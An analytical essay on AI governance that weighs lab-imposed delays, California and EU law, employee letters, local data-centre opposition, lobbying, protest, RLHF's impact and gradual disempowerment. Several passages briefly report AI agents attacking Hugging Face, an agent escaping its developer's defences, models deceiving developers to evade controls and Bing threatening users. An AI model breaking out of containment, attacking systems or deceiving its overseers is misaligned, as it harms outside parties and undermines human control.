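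Outsiders may soon have better evidence. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the employee-like access it had promised outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The researchers might be able to confirm when pretraining starts and whether staff keep to the 14-day rule, though nobody has announced that they will check either.

### How much six weeks is worth

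Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a company's three-month lead. The delay looks much smaller when measured against the overall progress of AI.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that time horizons double about every four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

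| Trend | Progress in six weeks |
|---|---|
| 14 to 15 points a year on Epoch's index | 1.6 to 1.7 points |
| Time horizon doubling every four months | A factor of about 1.3 |
| Time horizon doubling every 89 days | A factor of about 1.4 |

If the length of tasks a model can handle doubles every four months (about 122 days), six weeks (42 days) changes that length by a factor of 2^(42/122). A model that could have handled ten-hour tasks would instead handle tasks of about eight hours. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ten times what six weeks would bring.

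Even these figures probably overstate the effect. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits, and its rivals haven't agreed to wait. If one of them would have released the next leading model anyway, Anthropic's wait may hardly delay progress at the frontier.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic was also speeding up. METR estimated that the company's pace had doubled, basing this on a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's researchers saw staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and they interviewed about 15 key employees.

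Their main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The rounder figure of two is their judgement from all the evidence, and it is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them as saying they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

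METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff, who mostly used AI as an assistant, guessed in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if programmers write code 12 times faster, research may speed up by less, because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

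The result depends partly on where the comparison begins, as *Over eight months of progress in two* shows with Anthropic's figures from April. If the faster period starts with the model Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. In April the second calculation depended heavily on a single jump, to Mythos. METR's estimate is more reliable because it had data on several later models. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement. The Tech Trenches blogger, who uses Claude for programming every day, found several new versions worse than the ones they replaced.

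Readers can't check most of METR's work, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this is a drawback. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was deciding what the public could read about itself.

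If METR is right, the six-week delay makes only a small difference. If Anthropic's models improved at double the old rate for 46 weeks of a year and not at all for the other six, they would still improve as much as they would have in 92 weeks at the old rate. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its scaling policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Under the 2023 policy, a finding like that might have raised the question of whether Anthropic had to pause. McCandlish has promised a report on Anthropic's status under the current policy.

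### What the decisions did

| Decision | Main effect | Best evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Added safeguards to releases, with no known delay | The published policy and the safeguards themselves |
| Holding back Mythos | Delayed general release by about four months and moved early use to partners | The model was not on general sale |
| OpenAI's pauses | Delayed some training by weeks | Mostly OpenAI's own statements |
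| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Prevented one release and delayed a better model by a few weeks at most | The missing release, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks, if its dates are right | The share prospectus |
| The 14-day rule | Moves a new model's first two weeks of research use towards safety, or relabels some capability work as safety | None yet |

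None of these decisions prevented a capability. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, but the company was selling a stronger model within two months. Mechanize's founders would expect this, since they accept that people can delay a technology. But the list leaves out anything a company quietly decided not to build. A developer that abandons a dangerous project has little reason to announce it, and may worry that doing so would give others the idea.

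The decisions do refute the stronger claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to delay. Anthropic gave up months of sales of its best model and still completed a record share sale afterward. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training more than once and remained among the leading developers. Both companies withstood delays of weeks or months, but neither has yet tried one long enough to find the limit.

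The effect of a short delay depends on how the company uses it. OpenAI spent August rebuilding its defences, but an agent still got out in September. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin pretraining. Postponing the run again while a rival is pulling ahead would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six-week delay.

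## What laws, employees and public pressure have changed

In January Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to begin its next training run. Legislators, employees and protesters want to influence such decisions. They often claim success as soon as a law passes or a company announces a change, but it is better to ask whether anyone behaved differently, whether they would have done so anyway, and whether the change lasted.

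### California's attempts to regulate frontier models

California, home to many of the leading AI developers, has passed bills on AI safety three years running. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the first, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the California Legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

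Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that seven major companies, including Anthropic, were lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, xAI later backed the bill, and so did Anthropic after legislators took up its suggestions.

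Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that it singled out models for their size and cost, so it could miss small but dangerous ones and give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger than computing power. A crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, and a panel of experts had advised Newsom between the two decisions. Even so, the objection in his message was probably not his only reason for the veto.

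The third attempt was a pair of laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state sets requirements for auditors and registers them |
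| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No new duty |
| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million | None for declining an audit |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions Wiener made to his opponents. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. It would also have made developers publish their assessments of models they used only internally. The final law lets them send confidential summaries to a state office instead.

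The lower fine is a large concession. A developer that spent $500 million on the computing power for a model could have been fined $50 million under SB 1047 for a first violation that caused harm. Under SB 53 the maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in less than a day.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and there is no sign that the attack caused any of these. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls and so makes a catastrophe much more likely, but it is debatable whether the agents did that. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting without a user's request in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm.

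### What SB 53 made companies do

The leading developers already had safety frameworks when Newsom signed SB 53, so those frameworks were not a result of the law. Its clearest effects are on companies that might otherwise have published nothing, and on the consequences when a company breaks its commitments. A large developer must now follow its own framework and may not make seriously misleading statements about it. The law also protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger.

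But under SB 53 a developer still writes its own framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and works by another. If he is right, the law may change little about how a company works.

SB 1047 might have changed more. Its audits would have begun in 2026, and until July of that year OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. An auditor might have noticed this gap before the agents broke into Hugging Face, or might have found the written safety plan in order and missed the problem.

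The auditing laws of 2026 also lost their strongest parts. As of July, California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed the commission and made clear that no developer had to undergo an audit. It still opposed the bill, which passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The sponsor's own office called the signed law a "voluntary flexible framework" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

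Voluntary audits could still matter. One of the industry's best arguments against compulsory audits was that hardly any qualified AI auditors existed and nobody had agreed on how they should work. AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive, so that argument should weaken. The Alliance also worried that the bill, as it stood on 25 August, made audits relevant in lawsuits over harm from AI. That might lead companies to pay for audits to protect themselves in court.

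In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that closely follows SB 53 but adds compulsory yearly audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which combined audits with much larger fines and a ban on releasing dangerous models. The company may have changed its mind about audits, or it may have objected to them less than to the rest of SB 1047.

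### Whether the state laws will last

The technology industry prefers a single national AI law, but its first attempt to override state laws failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

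A presidential order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit can make a state reconsider one. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have been decisive, but the state might have weakened the law anyway, since the governor had doubts about it when he signed it and the state had already postponed it once.

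Congress could do far more than the courts to limit state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for openness about risk, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 covers openness and incident reports, and the Illinois bill adds audits. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah with his own safety bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

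The Democrats' victory in the November elections changed the prospects for the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed that it override only weaker state laws. Three days later the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to regulate how people use AI, while the federal government handles national and international risks (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). The June draft would have required large developers to be audited twice a year. If Congress kept that requirement, the country would have compulsory audits, and California's registered auditors might carry out some of them.

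### A binding law in Europe and a voluntary accord in Washington

The European Union has much stronger powers than California. Since August 2025, its AI Act of 2024 has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and extra duties on companies that offer the most powerful ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the largest fine under SB 53.

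Most of the leading developers agreed in 2025 to follow a European code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code has probably made companies document more of what they do, but much of it resembles frameworks they already had. The European Commission has had enforcement powers for only a few months, so we can't yet tell whether it would make a company withdraw a popular model.

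The rest of the Act has been less durable. Duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in late July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. They got part of what they wanted, but the EU might have postponed the duties without any lobbying, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late.

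President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. More than two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let in outside evaluators, so the accord may have added little for them, though it could make more difference at the companies that had promised less.

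In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. Companies may do more about security than they disclose, so the scores could be too low. Even so, companies seem to have treated these unenforceable promises very differently from one another.

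### Open letters and the people who sign them

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

The letter failed by its own standard, because no leading developer announced the pause it asked for. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but it had only just released GPT-4, and he didn't say that the letter was the reason. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in July Musk launched xAI to compete with both companies.

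The letter may have done more for the public debate. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT's success and warnings from well-known scientists also pushed politicians to act, so it is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

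Google's employees had more success in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. Around 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

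The employees almost certainly changed Google's behaviour, since the company had been seeking more military work. They didn't stop Project Maven. Other contractors took over, and in 2024 the software company Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million to develop it. The principles lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. The campaign therefore kept one company out of one kind of work for several years, which may be what the employees mainly wanted, but it failed as a way to keep the technology from the Pentagon.

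Employees' power also depends on how much their company needs them. In 2018 AI researchers were scarce and Google feared losing them. In 2024, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. A sit-in is easier to punish than a letter, but employees had also become easier to replace because many technology companies had been cutting staff.

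### What followed "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI employees, asked the American government, not the companies, to work on controlling the pace of AI. About five in six of the more than 1,100 first signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies supported them, so they were hardly opposing their employers.

AI companies and governments took several steps over the next five months. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In September, Amodei called for pacing, Altman agreed with him, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI, and Trump signed the accord. In November, OpenAI proposed shared limits and Anthropic delayed its next training run. A supporter of the letter could connect all of these events to it.

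OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the letter, and OpenAI and Amodei both gave the attack as a reason for slowing down. The attack could therefore explain their decisions without the letter. The letter and the later decisions probably also share a cause, since people inside these companies could see how fast their models were improving before the public could.

The employees made their request to the government, which has done little to meet it. The dialogue with China comes closest, but it has not produced any limit on training.

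The letter might also have had a less visible effect on the companies' leaders. An executive who wants to slow down has to worry that ambitious researchers will leave for a rival, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors found out that most of the staff would leave with Altman. After the letter, Amodei and Altman knew that hundreds of their employees wanted the industry to go more slowly, so a delay looked less likely to drive away their best people. Nobody has shown that either of them reasoned this way, but records of their discussions could settle it, for example by showing that a manager cited the letter when arguing for a delay.

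### Opposition to data centres

Residents have more direct power over AI than most employees do, because a developer can't build a data centre without land, electricity and usually a local permit. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months.

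The headline figures count delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Of the first $64 billion, opponents had blocked $18 billion, or 28%, and delayed the rest. The sums are also what developers said they planned to spend. Some developers consider several sites for one data centre, so a cancelled project may not reduce the country's computing power. Opposition and a shortage of electricity can also delay a project at the same time.

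Public pressure changes some projects without stopping them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to how much water it would use. The developer went ahead on the same site under the county's authority, but switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

Other data center projects look for new sites. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after local protests and said it would look for another in the same region. A pause in approvals, such as the one in Texas, doesn't by itself cancel projects. It gives officials time to work out who should pay for new power lines, and developers can wait or apply elsewhere.

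The tracker is good evidence that residents can keep a data centre out of their town, but only weak evidence that they slow AI down. To estimate the effect on AI, a researcher would have to follow each blocked project for several years and check whether the company built the same capacity elsewhere. Most of these residents complain about electricity bills, water and noise and aren't trying to slow AI, and many would be satisfied if the data centre were built a hundred miles away. Widespread opposition could still delay AI, because projects that move usually open later and developers could run out of places with enough power.

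Local anger has also reached national politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from November in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll doesn't show how many votes these issues changed, or what those voters want the winners to do.

### What money buys

The industry has spent heavily to shape the rules. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that backs candidates who favour light national regulation, had raised $125 million by early 2026. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who called for shared limits on AI that November. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

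Research on lobbying suggests that money matters less than these sums imply. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington, chosen at random from those that lobbyists worked on. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten. The side with more money was hardly more likely to win, partly because rich and poor organisations often fought on the same side. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

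Much of the American record on AI fits the pattern that blocking a change is easier than winning one. In 2024 the industry needed only a veto to stop a new law. In 2025 it asked the Senate to override state laws and lost 99 to 1. Colorado is an exception, because opponents of a law there got the state to weaken it after it had passed.

Lobbying can be worth the money even if it has only a small effect. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated that lobbying barely changed a policy's chance of becoming law, but that the average return was still over 130%. Suppose a safety law would cost AI companies $10 billion, and $125 million of political spending lowers its chance of passing by two percentage points. The spending saves the companies $200 million on average, although it makes no difference 98 times out of 100. Large budgets are therefore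 poor evidence that the industry controls the outcome. They also make it hard for campaigners to compete, because nobody makes a comparable profit from a law that prevents a disaster.

### How often protest works

Campaigners often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), which found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, and they were large enough for historians to have recorded them. Their success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a march is to persuade a company to delay a model.

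*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence by using rainfall to study the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, and once the researchers accounted for how likely rain was in each place, it was unrelated to local politics. Where the day was dry, more people came to the rallies, and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester seems to have brought them between 7 and 14 votes. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively.

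The study shows that a protest can change what politicians do, mainly by drawing in people who then organise and vote. The Tea Party had advantages that campaigners for slower AI may lack. One of the two main parties already shared most of its aims, and an election was 19 months away. AI's critics want different things from one another, ranging from cheaper electricity to a ban on superintelligence, and both parties have members on each side. Protesters who want to stop a particular training run have less time than the Tea Party had, since the developer may finish it before anyone can vote.

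## Whether influence helps and whether it lasts

The Tea Party study shows that protesters influenced votes, but not whether the policies that followed did more good than harm. A campaign to change the course of AI can likewise achieve all its goals and still leave people worse off, or bring about a real improvement that disappears within a few years.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman raised the problem of telling whether our influence helps or harms. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything that affects who is born could have consequences on that scale. Lenman argues that if the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, we have hardly any idea which actions are right.

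Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, replies that many of these cases are harmless. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to a dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects cancel out on average, so we can base our choice on the foreseeable ones. She worries more about complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

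*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. But even a blurred distinction is useful in practice, because people can investigate complex questions such as whether a slowdown in one country would move dangerous work to another. They have no way to investigate which pedestrian will have a tyrant for a great-grandchild. Most decisions about AI are of the complex kind.

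Suppose an action will either help or do an equal amount of harm, and has a 60% chance of helping. If *B* is the size of the effect, the expected benefit is

0.6*B* − 0.4*B* = 0.2*B*

A campaign that would save 1,000 lives if it helped, and cause 1,000 deaths if it backfired, is therefore worth 200 lives on average. If the possible harm were one and a half times as large as the benefit, the campaign would be worth nothing on average. When harm and benefit are equal, research that raised the chance of helping from 60% to 70% would double the campaign's value to 0.4*B*. But a campaigner who only knows that the chance is between 45% and 65% can't tell whether to go ahead, because the value could be anywhere from −0.1*B* to 0.3*B*.

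### Companies founded because of safety fears

Between 2015 and 2024, fear of dangerous AI helped create four companies that were trying to build very capable AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to its rivals, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

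Critics say these companies made the danger worse. The companies competed for researchers and money, and in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams make a disaster more likely. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept a long lead and used some of it to be careful.

Defenders doubt that Google would have been careful without competition. They also argue that many of the new companies' founders would otherwise have built similar systems for an employer they trusted less. The new companies also funded safety research, published safety frameworks and made the subject respectable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the head of Google DeepMind signed it too, and one of DeepMind's founders had worried about AI risk before the company existed, so Google might have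 taken the danger seriously without new rivals.

The acceleration is easier to document than the gain in safety, because products and investments leave records and a prevented disaster usually doesn't. This is a reason to be less confident about whether the net effect was good or bad, rather than to count only the harm.

### Training with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a smaller case that people have debated in more detail. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

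The same training made language models safer and easier to sell. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Models with this training also made things up less often.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had wanted to study more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Most researchers he talked to thought even simple training with human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of a simulation.

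Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI a few days closer. A 0.3% speedup over three years would be 3.3 days (0.003 × 1,095). He thinks companies could have got most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) soon anyway.

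Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagrees in the comments. He attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimates that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answers that ChatGPT took off because it was free, easy to use and much better than the public expected. Habryka guesses that total investment in AI in 2023, broadly defined, was $200–500 billion, which would make the extra $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano thinks an increase of that size might bring very capable AI one or two weeks closer. Habryka thinks this money was aimed more directly at general AI than most, so he gives it three to five times the weight, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks.

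In the LessWrong version of the discussion, Habryka later offers Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. In February 2023 it threatened some users and declared its love for another. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might have been the difference between a product people would pay for and one they wouldn't. But Microsoft quickly improved the chatbot's behavior by limiting the length of conversations, a crude fix of the kind Christiano had in mind.

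Another commenter sees a tension in Christiano's defence, because if others would soon have developed RLHF, his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replies that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. Anyone who discounts the acceleration because it would have happened anyway must also discount the safety benefit.

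The remaining question is whether having RLHF early advanced safety research by more than a few days or weeks. Christiano thinks it did, because researchers could study real failures instead of imagined ones, and because losing a week in 2018 would have interrupted little safety work. His critics worry that RLHF teaches models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, which hides faults without removing them. The estimates of lost time are all guesses, and Christiano is judging his own work, but the estimates are small enough that a moderate gain for safety research would outweigh the loss.

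### How long a change lasts

A safety law with a 5% chance of repeal each year would last 20 years on average (1 ÷ 0.05), though it would have only a 36% chance of surviving that long (0.95²⁰). Cutting the annual chance of repeal to 4% would add five years to the average.

The campaign's effect may also end before the law does, because the law might have passed later without the campaign. If the legislature would otherwise have had a 5% chance of passing it each year, the effect ends when the law is repealed or when it would have passed anyway, after about ten years on average. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls such events "exogenous nullifying events" because what the campaign did no longer matters after one of them.

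Tarsney examines longtermism, the view that we should judge our actions mainly by their effects on the very distant future. He compares two ways to give away $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Pandemic research might very slightly reduce the chance that civilisation ends, and he counts only the benefits more than 1,000 years from now.

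He considers two futures. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it spreads through space, and the resources within its reach grow with the cube of time. If *r* is the chance per year of a nullifying event, a simplified version of the two models gives

- on Earth: total value proportional to 1 ÷ *r*
- in space: total value proportional to 1 ÷ *r*⁴

This version leaves out any final limit on expansion and the time before people settle other stars. Each column of the table is scaled so that the value at a 1% annual chance is 1.

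| Chance of a nullifying event each year | Average duration | Value on Earth | Value in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 | 100,000,000 |

Nobody could tell an annual chance of 0.1% from one of 0.01% without thousands of years of records, yet in the space model the lower chance makes the value 10,000 times greater. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the chance is 1% and thinks there is a 1% probability that it is 0.01%. The unlikely case accounts for all but about a millionth of the expected value in that model. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. On some plausible assumptions, though, it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he considers that reliance a serious worry.

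An effect isn't valuable just because it lasts. Tarsney notes that anyone can make a difference that lasts a million years by burying an object that doesn't corrode. He also thinks that ignorance limits us more than weakness does. Someone with ordinary human abilities who knew the odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. We can't tell which institutions are about to become hard to change, or what would make a good one last.

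### Whether AI could make early choices permanent

In 2022, MacAskill found almost no cases of technological lock-in. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he explains why he expects AI to make lock-in of institutions and values more likely. Governments and movements usually change because their leaders die, their successors want something else, or the people who carry out orders refuse. AI could weaken all these causes. A ruler could train AI officials and soldiers to uphold a constitution, keep exact copies of them, and check each new generation against the originals. These officials would not retire or have to interpret the founders' wishes from an old document.

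If such a system cut the annual chance of losing a law from 5% to 0.1%, the law's average lifespan would rise from 20 years to 1,000. A bad law would last just as long as a good one, so lock-in raises the stakes of early choices without making good choices more likely.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also consider whether people could leave the hard questions until they have much better AI advisers. They accept this for some problems. But some decisions may come before those advisers are available, such as who controls the first very capable systems or who may claim resources in space.

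Permanence would require a lot to go right. The AI officials must understand the original values and keep them in situations nobody imagined, which is the alignment problem again. A rival state might also overthrow the system. Past regimes are poor evidence either way, since none had officials who could be copied. It seems reasonable to expect AI to make some institutions last much longer, but to be far less sure that any would last for ever.

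### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott, and without trying because the systems can't run without human work. Growers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and their customers can afford it mainly because someone needs the customers' work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% of it for over a century.

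If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when software can replace the strikers. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't, as in Dafoe's account of competition. Employers and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people even less useful.

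The losses then spread to politics. Citizens could ask the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies also needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to afford land, energy or food, and possibly lead to human extinction. They add that making each AI system obey its designers would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

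In a milder version, people might not complain for a long time. If the economy grew tenfold while the share that people control fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much to spend as before but no control over the other 80%.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, since AI development relies on stable states, paying customers and long supply chains. If disempowerment damaged those, AI progress might stall while people could still recover.

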